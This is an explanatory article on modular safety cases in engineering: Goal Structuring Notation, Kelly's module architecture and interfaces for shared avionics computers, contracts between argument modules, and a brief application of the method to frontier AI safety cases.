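# Modular safety cases and the contracts that join them

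## Safety cases, modules and shared aircraft computers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A modular safety case splits that argument into parts that different people can write, review and replace separately, and it records what each part relies on the others for. Engineers developed the method around 2000 for aircraft whose functions had begun to share computers. Safety cases themselves are older and more widespread, and companies write them for oil platforms, railways, medical devices and military equipment.

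### What a safety case contains

Interest in safety cases grew after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when explosions and fire on a North Sea oil platform killed more than 160 people. The public inquiry concluded that a platform's formal safety assessment should take the form of a safety case, as McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) recount in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. The inquiry also called for the safety case to be updated regularly and after any major change in circumstances.

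A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence such as test reports. Holloway, who works at NASA, writes in *Safety Case Notations* that evidence is unexplained without an argument, and that nobody should be convinced by an argument that has no evidence behind it. Holloway adds that these arguments are rarely deductive, and that they establish their conclusions to some level of confidence rather than with the certainty of a geometric proof.

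Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the notation's reference document, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which explains the symbols using the example of an automated factory press. In words, the argument is as follows.

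The top *goal*, GSN's term for a claim, is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a particular plant. Three items of *context* specify what the claim is about: the design of the press, the way people operate it, and the plant. A *strategy* explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. One strategy here deals with each identified operating hazard in turn, and a second relies on compliance with safety standards. One of the hazards is that the drive machinery traps an operator's hands. Two goals address it. The first is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, and the second is that the press halts safely if anybody tampers with the cage. The first rests on a claim that the design provides adequate protection, which is supported by a *solution*, GSN's term for a reference to evidence, in this case an inspection report. The second has no evidence yet,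 and the example shows it as unfinished.

When an author attaches context to a goal, it applies to everything beneath that goal, and nothing beneath may contradict it. If the context specifies a particular design of press, for example, an inspection report on a press of a different design would not support the claim, however thorough the inspection.

The diagram also makes weak points easier to find. A strategy that covers "all identified hazards" leaves out any hazard that nobody identified, so the argument needs some reason to believe the list is complete. SCSC says explicitly that GSN only documents what an author asserts, so an argument drawn in GSN can still be false.

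### From separate computers to shared ones

Aircraft electronics used to have a *federated* architecture. Systems such as the autopilot, the flight management system and the yaw damper (which steadies the aircraft's nose from side to side) each had their own computer and backup hardware, and exchanged little with the others. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) describes two benefits. Because the systems shared so little, faults had few ways to spread between them, and engineers could develop the certification argument for each system more or less independently.

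Separate boxes were expensive, and functions that barely communicate cannot do much together. Manufacturers therefore moved towards integrated modular avionics (IMA), in which several functions run on shared computers and networks. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)*, guidance from the European regulator EASA, describes the shared equipment as flexible, reusable and interoperable. On the Airbus A380, the approach halved the number of processor units in the avionics, according to ESA's *Airbus A380* (2014). For the Boeing 787, Aviation Today's *Boeing 787 Integration's Next Step* (2005) reported that a common core system would host up to 80 functions and replace more than 100 separate units. Mike Sinnett, Boeing's chief systems engineer for the aircraft, expected to be able to add functions ten years later without depending on the maker of the core. GE, which supplies the core computer,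 says the 80 applications on it come from more than 60 vendors.

Sharing a computer removes the physical barriers that the separate safety arguments depended on. Kelly explains in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that a failure in one function may now spread to others through common memory or a common communications link. Sharing also makes the suppliers depend on one another. In federated systems, integration had been fairly simple, since each program was compiled and loaded onto its own computer. The US regulator, the FAA, issued a handbook for IMA partly to inform suppliers and integrators of their commitments to each other.

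When Rushby wrote, regulators approved an aircraft as a whole and had no way to approve its components separately. The later guidance document DO-297 addressed this gap. Conventional safety cases also described a complete system in a fixed arrangement, whereas the attraction of IMA was that the arrangement could change during the aircraft's life.

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, considered two ways to extend the conventional safety case to such a system and rejected both. The first was to argue in advance that every possible configuration is safe. Kelly judged this "infeasibly expensive" for all but a small number of processors and functions. For example, if each of ten functions can run on any of four processors, there are 4¹⁰ ways to place them, or just over a million. An eleventh function raises the total to over four million. Limits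 on memory and timing rule out many of these placements, but engineers still have to show which ones, and the remaining placements differ in which functions compete for the same processor.

Engineers could instead pick one configuration and write the safety case for that. This is feasible, but a later addition would need a new case, so it gives up the flexibility that justified sharing computers in the first place. Kelly observed that large parts of a conventional case often need no reassessment after a change. But engineers find it hard to justify leaving those parts alone, because the case has no formal boundaries where they can show that the effects of a change stop, so they reassess the whole case.

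Kelly proposed dividing the safety case along the same lines as the system, as far as possible. Each *module* of the case has its own claims, argument, evidence and context, and an interface that lists what the module offers to other modules and what it depends on. If the engineers can show that a change leaves the interface and the module's agreements with other modules intact, they have grounds for not re-examining those other modules.

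### One argument that relies on another

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. Rushby uses the software of the reverser and the engine controller to show why two programs on one aircraft are hard to treat separately. The controller supplies thrust data to the reverser, and both run on the same computer system, according to Rushby's slides on the same work.

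The team's argument that the reverser software is safe will at some point depend on the claim that the reverser acts correctly for the thrust the engine is producing. That claim is little use if the thrust figure is wrong, but the team has no evidence about the engine controller, which another company may have written.

In a modular case, the reverser team states explicitly the missing claim that the engine controller supplies correct and recent thrust data. Within the reverser's module, this claim is a *goal requiring support*. The controller team has the test results and design analyses, so it establishes the claim in its own module and offers it as a *public goal*. If the reverser team already knows which module will do this, it can point to that module directly with a GSN symbol called an *away goal*. Otherwise, the two goals can be matched later, when the integrator knows which controller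 the aircraft will have.

Two claims can use the same words and still not match. Suppose the reverser's argument requires readings no more than 50 milliseconds old, while the controller's team has shown its readings to be correct when they are up to half a second old. Each argument may be sound, and each contains a claim about "correct and recent thrust data", but together they allow the reverser to act on readings that are too old. Somebody has to compare the contexts as well as the claims, and record the result.

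Because the two programs share a computer, the safety case must also show that a fault in the controller software will not overwrite the reverser's memory or use up its processor time. Neither team can establish this from its own program, so the claim belongs in a module about the platform. That module covers partitioning, the mechanisms outside both programs that keep them from disturbing each other. The controller's argument may also rest on assumptions about the reverser while the reverser's argument rests on assumptions about the controller. Rushby warns that such circular reasoning can be unsound unless engineers set it up with care.

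This work can let the reverser team keep its argument as written when the manufacturer changes supplier. The makers of the new controller must first establish the same claim in a compatible context, and somebody must check that the new program introduces no new interactions.

Safety cases had been split up before. British defence standards already required a software safety case within the case for the whole system, and British railway companies submitted separate cases for infrastructure, trains and stations. Kelly worried that such divisions easily go wrong. Two teams may each assume that the other is dealing with a hazard, so the overall argument omits it even though neither document contains an obvious error. Because safety is not, in Kelly's phrase, a "sum of parts" property, at least one module has to deal with the interactions between components.

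### Two meanings of "contract"

Engineers who write about modular safety use the word *contract* for agreements between components and for agreements between arguments. Either kind can exist without the other.

An *assume-guarantee contract* states that a component, which is a piece of hardware or software, will behave in a specified way provided its surroundings behave in a specified way. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, give the example of software that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left, which might guarantee accurate output if the sensors provide accurate and timely input. McGeorge and Glomsrud write such a contract as a pair, K = (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions about everything outside the component and G is the guarantee. The pair describes behaviour but contains no reason to believe that the component will behave that way.

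Reasons belong in the safety case. A *safety case contract* joins two or more of its modules. It records that a public goal in one module supports a goal requiring support in another, and why the contexts of the two are compatible. Graydon and Bate call it a "safety argument contract". McGeorge and Glomsrud use both kinds of contract together, and to avoid confusion they give the modules that join their arguments a different name.

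The engine controller shows how problems can arise with one type of contract but not the other. It might deliver accurate thrust data on every flight while its safety argument cites tests of an earlier version of the software. The controller then meets its assume-guarantee contract, but the safety case contract joins the reverser's argument to a claim without valid support. Alternatively, the modules might match on paper while a sensor on the engine drifts out of tolerance. The controller's assumption has then failed and its guarantee no longer applies, but the safety case documents are unchanged.

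### The same problem in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a safety case for such a system as a structured argument that it is safe within a particular training or deployment context. AISI takes its general definition directly from an older engineering standard, the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope in which the case holds. Kelly's list for aircraft was the same, except that it used "context" instead of "scope".

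The size of the argument depends on what the model can do. A developer who can show that a model lacks the capability to cause catastrophic harm mainly needs good tests of that capability. For models with much more dangerous capabilities, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes arguing either that the safeguards around the model work or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. An argument from safeguards is larger because it may have to cover the model's training, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the monitoring of its use and the people who respond to an alarm. Few experts can judge the evidence on all of these.

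A company may offer one general-purpose model both as a chat assistant and as an agent that runs code, with different tools and users for each, and it may revise the model and the safeguards on separate schedules. Each combination is in effect another configuration. Like an aircraft manufacturer, a developer cannot write a new safety case for every configuration, and a case for any one combination soon goes out of date as the model and safeguards change.

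In its 2024 plans, AISI judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the day. It proposed instead to write detailed sketches of parts of such cases, which might later serve as building blocks. Whether these blocks can be fitted together is less clear than it was for aircraft, where engineers can build barriers between two programs and test the barriers. But as with the reverser and the engine controller, the underlying question is when separately sound arguments combine into a sound whole.

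## Deciding where to divide the argument

Engineers can divide a safety case in many places. The choice affects how much each team must know about the others' work and how much of the case will need revising after a later change.

Kelly describes two directions in which to divide an argument. Vertical division follows the hierarchy of claims, so that the claims of one argument become the objectives of another. For example, the safety case for a whole aircraft system will include claims about its software, which the software team's own safety case then has to establish.

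Horizontal division separates an argument from something it assumes. For example, one module might contain the argument that the engineers have identified all the system's hazards. Another would then contain the argument that they have sufficiently mitigated all the identified hazards, with the first claim as its context. The second module provides little assurance without the first, even though the first doesn't address mitigation.

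Most safety cases need both kinds of division. In one of Kelly's examples, a top-level module argues that a system is safe because each of its three functions is safe. The argument is divided vertically, with two of those claims left to modules about the functions. The top-level module also takes as context, from a separate module, the claim that the functions are independent. If that claim fails, the top-level conclusion does not follow, even if all three functions are safe.

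### Criteria that pull against each other

The simplest plan is to write one module for each component of the system. Kelly compares this with dividing by safety function and dividing by hazard. Dividing by safety function puts everything that bears on a function in one place, which helps anyone assessing it. But several systems may contribute to one function, and one system may contribute to several functions. Dividing by hazard also makes the safety reasoning easy to follow, but hazards cut across systems and companies, so the manufacturer would in effect have to set up a project team for each hazard.

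To choose between such plans, Kelly borrows four criteria from software design:

- Each module should address objectives that belong together (*cohesion*) and should refer to other modules as little as possible (low *coupling*).
- Boundaries should match the division of work between teams and the contracts between companies, so that it is clear who is responsible for what.
- The architecture should have defined points where engineers can attach new arguments, for example when they add a function.
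- Arguments that are likely to change should be in different modules from arguments that are likely to stay the same.

These criteria often conflict. Dividing the argument by hazard produces cohesive modules that don't match the companies involved well, while dividing it by component tends to do the opposite.

Even a division that looks natural can fail one of the tests. In *High Level Organization of Safety Arguments*, Bates, Bate and McDermid consider a computer system whose safety case has one module for hardware and one for software. Several standards already separate the two, and a reader can easily see what each module covers. Bates and colleagues judged that this split would also make it easier to find which parts of the case a change affects. They still rejected it for long-term use because the two modules could need many references to each other. For instance, a program's behaviour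 depends on the processor as well as the code.

Bates and colleagues' remedy was a third module for arguments that concern both the hardware and the software, such as those about run-time behaviour and the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor. The software module then covers only the software's contribution to hazards, and the hardware module only the physical properties of the platform. If the manufacturer changes the hardware without creating new system-level hazards, they expect the software module to need no changes. They base this prediction on the structure of the argument and did not test it on a real change. The third module has a drawback under Kelly's second criterion. Where different companies supply the hardware and the software, it belongs naturally to neither, so somebody has to take responsibility for it.

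The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of British aerospace companies, wrote a modular safety case for the software of an aircraft's mission computer in parallel with the project's conventional safety case (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007, *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*). To decide where to divide the modular case, the group began with the changes it expected over the aircraft's life, including new requirements from the Ministry of Defence, requests from air and ground crews, and hardware or software tools becoming obsolete. There were too many possible combinations to consider, so the group selected a smaller set using criteria such as likelihood, size, frequency and connection to safety. It then looked for boundaries that would contain the effects of those changes, taking account of how much assurance each part needed.

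Many of the scenarios led to trade-offs. An arrangement that contained the effects of one change might spread those of another, and the best structure for the safety case might not suit the best structure for the software. The group therefore assessed the two structures together and revised them several times. Fenn and colleagues also point out that if nobody expects the system to change, a modular case may not be worth the extra work, although it can still help several teams share the writing.

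Later work gives more reasons why the modules of an argument seldom match the components of a system one to one. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, name four factors that make such a match impractical: how modular the evidence is, how modular the system is, where the applicable standard sets boundaries, and who works on which parts. For instance, a single set of tests may cover several components, and splitting its results among modules would only make them harder to interpret. The working group's later process therefore lets the safety case's architect combine several software components into a "block", and gives each block one argument module.

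### Fourteen modules for a shared aircraft computer

Kelly applied the four criteria to integrated modular avionics (IMA), in which programs are called *applications*. He started from an undivided argument that C. H. Pygott, a researcher at Britain's defence research agency, had written for a generic avionics system. Kelly sorted its claims into modules, giving each application its own. For a computer that runs two applications, the result is 14 modules. Ideally, engineers would write ten of them once for the platform, whatever applications it runs, and redo the other four for each configuration.

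| Module | What it argues | When engineers write it |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | The platform is safe in any of its possible configurations | Once |
| Configuration rules | The rules for combining and placing applications are safe | Once |
| Hardware | Software executes correctly on the target hardware | Once |
| Compilation | The compilation process is correct | Once |
| Resources | Applications have enough time, memory and communications, and can rely on them | Once |
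| Non-interference | Applications do not disturb one another unintentionally | Once |
| Interaction integrity | The mechanism for intended communication is sound | Once |
| Platform fault management | The platform detects faults and locks out faulty resources | Once |
| Mode change | The platform can move applications between processors and preserve their state | Once |
| Transients | The platform is safe while it starts up and shuts down | Once |
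| Application A | Application A is safe | For each configuration |
| Application B | Application B is safe | For each configuration |
| Application interactions | The applications are safe in combination | For each configuration |
| Specific configuration | This particular set of applications, placed in this way, is safe | For each configuration |

The top-level module contains a claim about every possible configuration. The module on configuration rules lets engineers support that claim without writing a million separate cases. It contains an argument that certain rules for combining and placing applications are safe. The module for a specific configuration can then rely on those rules and on the arguments for the individual applications, without comparing the configuration with all the others. Kelly describes a similar approach in which engineers approve "blueprints" that cover whole classes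 of configuration. Rules that permit many arrangements are hard to defend, but tightening them may exclude arrangements that would have been safe.

The other platform modules supply claims that every application needs, such as that no application can overwrite another's memory. Kelly calls this kind of argument a "backplane", after the circuit board that connects the other boards in a computer.

Making each argument only once is an ideal that some of the ten modules will not meet. Kelly expects the hardware module to make a general argument, with further modules supporting it for each choice of hardware. The module on starting up and shutting down may also need additions for individual applications.

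Railway engineers had already separated general arguments from particular ones. A European railway standard distinguishes safety cases for a generic product, for a generic application of that product, and for one specific application. Kelly describes how the safety case for re-signalling a particular stretch of line might refer to a case for using a certain points machine (the motor that moves the rails) at a certain type of junction. That case might in turn refer to one for the points machine itself.

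### Why interactions need their own modules

The arguments for applications A and B could both be sound while the two applications together are dangerous. Pygott's original argument, which Kelly reprints, gives several ways for this to happen. Suppose one process starts up faster than another with which it normally exchanges data. The fast process receives no reply and reports that the slow one has failed. If this happens repeatedly, the system may use up much of its spare capacity before any real fault has occurred. During shutdown, if an application that supplies data to the engine manager closes too early, the engine manager might run up uncontrollably. In normal operation, two processes can become stuck while each waits for the other to finish something.

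Examining one process at a time would not reveal these problems. Engineers call such effects *emergent behaviour*, because they arise from the combination. Kelly says a modular safety case can deal with them, but the architect has to provide modules for doing so.

The module on application interactions has one branch for intended interactions and one for unintended interactions. Suppose application A is meant to send application B a number over a data bus, which is a shared communication line. B might receive a wrong number because A sent the wrong one, or because the bus corrupted the right one. Engineers must argue that A sends the right number separately for each configuration, because that depends on what A and B do. They can argue just once, in the module on interaction integrity, that the bus carries numbers without corrupting them, since that depends on the platform.

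For unintended interactions, such as overwritten memory, the interactions module identifies the forms that matter in a given configuration, and the platform's non-interference module supplies most of the support by appealing to protections built into the platform. Kelly takes from the railway standard the example of a faulty processor that "babbles", flooding a shared bus with meaningless messages that disturb another processor. This doesn't fit neatly into either the intended or the unintended branch, because the designers intended the connection but not its effect. An architect who divides the argument this way therefore has to assign babbling to one branch explicitly, or the people writing each branch may assume that the other covers it.

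Engineers could omit the interactions module and have each component's module cover its own interactions. *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, by Bates, Bate and colleagues, compares the two arrangements for an aircraft's stores management system, which controls the selection, release and jettison of stores such as missiles and fuel tanks. The system's software has three main parts: a manager, the stations that hold the stores, and the stores themselves.

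Without an interactions module, each of the three arguments must show that its part interacts safely with the others, and must refer to matching claims in their modules. With an interactions module, each argument can rely on the claim that all hazardous interactions between modules are safe, which the separate module supports. Bates and colleagues preferred this arrangement because it needs fewer links. The reduction is modest for three parts, because there are only three pairs to consider. Ten parts would have up to 45 pairs, and without an interactions module, each pair's interaction might have to be covered in both parts' arguments.

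Kelly notes that a reader can understand a function more easily when its module also covers its interactions, but the safety case is then harder to maintain. Collecting the interactions in a separate module has the opposite effect, and it does not make them easier to analyse.

### Translating between civil and military assurance levels

Two modules may fail to fit together because they follow different standards. British military software had safety integrity levels (SILs) under Defence Standard 00-55, whereas civil aircraft software has development assurance levels (DALs) under the guidance document DO-178B. Both schemes require more rigorous development where failure would be more dangerous. But if a military system's safety case requires a certain SIL, a supplier's claim to have reached a certain DAL does not directly meet the requirement.

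Kelly proposes a translation module between the two. Its public goal is the SIL claim that the military safety case needs. The module divides this claim into the standard's individual requirements, such as those on testing, coding standards and the choice of programming language.

Kelly also works upwards from the DAL claim, which the supplier's module supports. DO-178B specifies what a developer must do to reach each level, so a valid DAL claim implies that the developer did each of those things. The main work is then to show how these smaller civil claims support the smaller military ones. Kelly links them directly in the diagram but expects a real translation to need longer chains of argument. The supplier will have to produce new evidence where the military standard requires something the civil one does not.

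The translation module lets the other two modules keep their own terms. A well-defined translation may also be reusable when another military project buys civil software.

### Designing the system and its safety case together

A system's design limits how well its safety case can be divided. If two functions depend heavily on each other's internal workings, moving the boundary between their modules will not make their arguments independent. In *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, Bate and Kelly (2003) therefore recommend choosing the architectures of the system and its safety case together, while the design is still easy to change.

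Their method starts with a model of the components and their interactions. For each interaction, the engineers write an argument in Goal Structuring Notation that the design will meet its objectives, including safety, ease of change and cost. Where the argument could take more than one route, the engineers have a design choice to make. They count the assumptions on each route as disadvantages and the justifications as advantages. They then turn any claims that still lack support into questions about the design, revise the design in light of the answers, and repeat the process in more detail.

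Bate and Kelly try this on a control loop, in which a sensor takes measurements, a calculation component works out a response and an actuator carries it out. A health monitor checks that the loop is working properly. The monitor could rely on the calculation component's reports on its own health. This keeps the monitor simple, but a failing component may not report its condition correctly, and the two components need a contract that engineers must revisit when either one changes. If the monitor instead observes the component's inputs and outputs directly, it is easier to protect from faults elsewhere, but it is more complex and more likely to need changes when the calculation component changes. This design choice also determines which dependencies the safety case must record.

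The choice of scheduling method has similar consequences. In the example, each task runs in a fixed time slot. This makes the timing predictable, which Bate and Kelly treat as essential. But an engineer who wants to change a task may have to move or resize the slots. They suggest considering a method that ranks tasks by priority, because it copes better with additions and tasks that overrun. They treat ease of change as a benefit to weigh against others, but timing requirements as mandatory. Their version of the IMA architecture adds a module on timing to support the module on resources.

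The example covers only an early stage of design. Bate and Kelly needed more information to answer six of the ten questions they derived about timing. The exercise therefore shows how a draft safety argument can guide a design, but it does not measure how much effort the method would save over a system's life.

### Signs of a bad division

One sign of a poorly divided argument is a hazard, or an interaction between components, that no module addresses. Kelly also warns that a team may refine its own module far beyond what the system needs while another module, on which the first depends, remains weak. Two teams may also address the same objective, which wastes money but does not in itself make the system less safe.

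Engineers can find some faults in the division only by imagining changes to the system. Kelly adapts a technique from software design in which engineers list foreseeable changes and work out which modules each would affect. If two unrelated changes affect the same module, its contents may not belong together. For example, if engineers would have to revise a module both for a new data bus and for a new version of application A, it probably combines a platform argument with an application argument, and they should consider splitting it. If one small change affects many modules, those modules probably depend on each other too much.

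An argument can also be divided too far. Smaller modules can confine a change more narrowly, but each one adds an interface and more links to manage. Bates and colleagues suggest that the architect stop dividing when another split would not improve a reader's understanding of the plan. On the mission computer, Fenn and colleagues found that having many modules could distract readers from the main argument. The working group responded by placing modules inside larger container modules and preventing modules outside a container from referring to those inside it.

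## Stating what each module claims and relies on

Once the architect has decided where to divide the argument, each team has to write its module's interface. Kelly points out a similar, earlier practice in the European railway standard, which reserves one part of every safety case for its links to others. That part lists the safety cases it depends on and shows that any safety conditions they impose have been met.

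### The seven items

Kelly's interface for a modular safety case has seven items. The table shows the entries for "TopLevelArg", the top-level module described in the previous section. The module's argument is that System X is safe because its functions A, B and C are each safe and are independent of one another.

| Item | What the author lists | Entry for TopLevelArg |
|---|---|---|
| Goals addressed | Claims that other modules can use | System X is acceptably safe |
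| Evidence presented | Tests, analyses and other evidence in the module | None |
| Context defined | Scope and definitions, along with assumptions and justifications | The safety-related functions of System X |
| Goals requiring support | Claims left for another module, which the author need not know | Function C is acceptably safe |
| Goals held elsewhere | Claims that a named module establishes | Function A is acceptably safe; function B is acceptably safe; all functions are independent |
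| Evidence held elsewhere | Evidence in a named module | None |
| Context held elsewhere | Context in a named module | None |

The claim in the first row, that System X is safe, depends on four more claims in the other rows, and nobody has yet named a module to establish the one about function C. The lack of evidence in TopLevelArg is not a fault in itself, because this module only combines other arguments, and the evidence belongs in the modules about the functions. The list of functions is also useful, because an engineer who knows of a safety-related function missing from it can object without reading the rest of the argument.

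As with the thrust reverser, a claim counts as held elsewhere only if the author already knows which module establishes it. In one of Kelly's examples, a software team decided how rigorously to develop its program by assuming that a hardware interlock will prevent the worst outcome. An existing hardware module contains the argument for the interlock, so the team refers to that module's claim by name.

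Kelly compares the interface to an assume-guarantee specification of a program. The goals addressed are the guarantee, while the assumptions are the goals requiring support and the three kinds of reference. The module's own evidence and context must also remain valid when engineers join it to other modules, so nothing in those modules may contradict them.

The goals a module addresses need not mention safety. In the mission-computer project, Fenn and colleagues found that modules about physical parts of the system often contained only claims that a part had certain defined properties. The safety argument for the whole system emerged only when the group joined the modules.

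### Symbols for claims that cross a boundary

Kelly added symbols to GSN so that authors could draw these links. SCSC defines the current set in version 3 of its standard, from May 2021. Bueno Momčilović's *OntoGSN* (2025, last revised January 2026), a machine-readable description of the notation, is still based on that version.

The standard describes two kinds of diagram. An *argument view* shows the claims and evidence inside one module, while an *architecture view* shows only the modules and the links between them. In both, an arrow with a solid head means support and one with a hollow head means context. A single arrow in an architecture view may summarise many links. For example, a solid-headed arrow from TopLevelArg to the module on function A shows that at least one claim in TopLevelArg draws support from that module, but not which claim.

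| Symbol | Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Module | Rectangle with a small tab at the top left | A module, in an architecture view |
| Module reference | The same shape, in an argument view | The whole argument of the named module |
| Public goal | Goal with a miniature module symbol at the top right | A claim that other modules may refer to |
| Away goal | Rectangle with a claim above a dividing line and a module's name below it | A particular claim in the named module |
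| Away context | Context symbol with a module's name | An item of context in the named module |
| Away solution | Semicircle on top of a rectangle with a module's name | A reference to evidence in the named module |
| Away assumption or away justification | Half-ellipse on top of a rectangle, with the letter A or J | An assumption or justification in the named module, typically for use in contracts |
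| To be supported by contract | Mark centred beneath a goal | Another module will support this claim, through a contract that the author does not name |
| Contract reference | Rectangle with small tabs at the top left and bottom right | The contract that records how other modules support this claim |
| Interface connector | Small square on the edge of a module | The particular interface that a link uses |

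Authors can also put the miniature module symbol on context, evidence, assumptions and justifications to make them public. The away symbols must repeat the original wording exactly, so an author who reuses another module's claim cannot make it stronger.

Kelly's diagram of TopLevelArg shows three ways to rely on another module. Function A's claim is an ordinary goal with a module reference beneath it. Under the current standard, the claim therefore rests on the entire argument in function A's module. Function B's claim is an away goal, which points to one claim in function B's module. Function C's claim has only a diamond beneath it, GSN's symbol for a goal that still needs developing.

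The diamond was ambiguous in practice. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that readers of the mission-computer case could not tell whether a module's own team still had to develop a claim or whether another module would support it. The working group therefore proposed the mark that means "to be supported by contract". SCSC adopted it and does not allow the diamond and this mark on the same goal.

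The group also wanted to avoid what it called "hard-wired" links. Its applications module needed the claim that the computer's architecture prevents undesired communication between applications. The group did not need to know how the architecture does this, but an away goal or a module reference would have required it to name the supporting module in advance. With the contract mark, an integrator can later replace the supporting module without editing the applications module, but someone reading only the applications module cannot see where the support comes from.

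An away goal repeats a claim's wording and identifier and the name of its module, so the diagram can stay the same if the supporting team changes only its internal reasoning. Somebody still has to check that the link remains valid, but Fenn and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they say that an away goal makes it necessary to revise one module after any change to the other.

### Using an away goal as support or as context

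An author who places an away goal beneath a claim as support asserts that the borrowed claim helps to establish the local one. According to SCSC, the author also asserts that the borrowed claim's context is consistent with the context and assumptions of the local claim. If the contexts clash, as they did over the age of the thrust readings, the second assertion is false even if both arguments are sound.

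The author may not add an argument beneath the away goal. Fenn and colleagues explain that an away goal is only a reference, so an argument attached to it would support the reference rather than the claim. They make an exception inside contracts, which connect a claim that lacks support with one that provides it. An author who finds the borrowed claim too weak can ask the other team to strengthen it, or can put additional support beside it.

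In TopLevelArg, the away goal about independence is context for the strategy of arguing about one function at a time, and a hollow-headed arrow connects the two. The whole strategy, not just one branch of the argument, therefore depends on a claim that another team has to establish.

Kelly also suggests using away goals to replace weak justifications. Suppose a team argues that a component is reliable enough for one application because it has worked well in another. The argument holds only if the two applications are similar enough. In ordinary GSN, the team can assert that similarity in a justification, which is a single sentence with no supporting argument. An away goal instead points to a module that argues for the similarity. Someone has to write that argument, but a reviewer can then check it.

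References to evidence and context create similar obligations. For instance, an author who refers to another module's list of hazards accepts the list as that module defines it, including any omissions.

### What may stay hidden

Kelly argues that the interface of a safety case module should be a *grey box*. It can omit the steps of the reasoning and the less important claims, but it must list every item of context and every piece of evidence, however deep in the argument it appears. Kelly considered the "black box" interface that software engineers often use, which describes only what a component does from the outside, but judged it too risky for safety arguments.

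In an example from Fenn and colleagues, a module on a computer's architecture makes a public claim about its partitions, the protected areas in which programs run. The claim appears to cover all of them, but an item of context further down limits the argument to two, p and q. If the interface contained only the public claim, the team behind a program in a third partition could rely on protection that nobody had shown to exist.

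A module's author has to look for context both above and below a public claim. The claim inherits context from the claims above it, and a restriction below it may narrow what the argument establishes. Fenn and colleagues require the record of a match between modules to include both kinds of context. Kelly says that undeclared assumptions can make it unsafe to reuse a component, and cites the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket.

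Evidence has to be visible because it often contains assumptions too. An analysis might treat two parts of a system as independent for simplicity, while a design description in another module shows that one depends on the other. A reviewer who saw only the analysis's favourable conclusion could not notice the conflict.

SCSC's standard is less strict. Its default interface includes the module's version information, the public goals, the goals requiring support, and all the context relevant to either kind of goal. It includes evidence only if the author has made it public. An author can publish further interfaces that show less, for example to protect commercial secrets or to spare other teams unnecessary detail. In the standard's example, the hardware and software developers can each receive an interface with only the safety requirements that concern them. But an interface that includes a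 goal must also include that goal's context.

The same applies when one module contains others. The container's author can publish an inner module's claim in the container's interface, and can give it a new identifier, but must publish the related context with it.

The difference over evidence matters most when the modules come from different companies. A supplier may be willing to publish a claim and its context but not the analysis behind them. The standard allows this, but Kelly's rule would also require the integrator to see enough of the analysis to check it against the other modules' analyses.

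### Wording claims at the boundary

Even a complete interface can be hard to use if its claims are worded too narrowly. Kelly gives three pieces of advice.

Kelly recommends stating the outcome and not the mechanism. Suppose an application's safety depends on other applications not overwriting its memory. Kelly would have its team write only that no other application can overwrite the memory, and leave the explanation of how to the platform's module. A claim that named a particular memory management unit, a piece of hardware that controls which memory each program can reach, would no longer fit if the manufacturer later chose a computer with a different form of protection, even one that was just as good.

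The mechanism remains partly visible because, under the grey-box rule, the platform's interface still lists the evidence about the memory management unit. Reviewers may need that information, for example to check whether two safeguards meant to be independent both rely on the same unit.

Kelly also advises authors to state what they will accept rather than what they would like. The thrust reverser in the first section needed thrust readings no more than 50 milliseconds old. Its team might prefer a limit of 10 milliseconds, but writing that into the claim would exclude a controller that always delivers readings within 30 milliseconds, which is safe. A supplier can easily do better than a limit, but an unnecessarily strict one may leave the integrator without a match.

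Kelly takes this distinction from a British approach in which engineers reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The *limit* separates intolerable risks from tolerable ones, and the *objective* tolerable risks from negligible ones. Ideally, the author makes both clear by defining in the context what counts as acceptable. This is useful because the approach still requires engineers to reduce tolerable risks where they reasonably can.

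The last piece of advice is to avoid restricting the context more than necessary. Suppose one module's argument assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C, and another's assumes 20–30°C. Both assumptions hold only at exactly 20°C, so the combined argument covers almost no realistic use. Kelly compares this to qualifying a mains power adaptor. A manufacturer that has qualified an adaptor for 110 to 250 volts can sell it for use with either 110–120 or 230–240 volt supplies.

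The evidence has to cover the temperature range a module states, so an author cannot solve the temperature problem just by writing a wider range. If a team has tested its equipment only between 10 and 20°C, it needs more tests before it can claim that the equipment works at 30°C. Some arguments also hold only under narrow conditions, and their authors must say so.

This advice works better for the claims a team offers than for those it needs. In an example from SCSC, one module requires a property to hold seven days a week, but the supporting module establishes it only for Monday to Friday. The supporting team could look for evidence about weekends. But if nobody will use the system at weekends, the team that wrote the requirement should narrow it to weekdays.

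### How many claims to publish

Kelly allows an author to publish claims from any level of an argument, but does not expect every claim to be public. Choosing which claims to publish is hardest when the author does not know who will use the module. Some vendors of operating systems for safety-critical equipment offer a "certification pack" of raw evidence, usually for an extra fee. Kelly compares this to a builder who gives a house buyer the materials and asks them to build the house. To supply a partly finished safety case instead, a vendor has to predict which claims its customers will need, such as the claim that programs cannot interfere with each other's memory.

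Fenn and colleagues recommend publishing as few claims as possible, because engineers then have fewer links to check after a change. But a module with more public claims is easier to reuse, since a new customer is more likely to find the one it needs.

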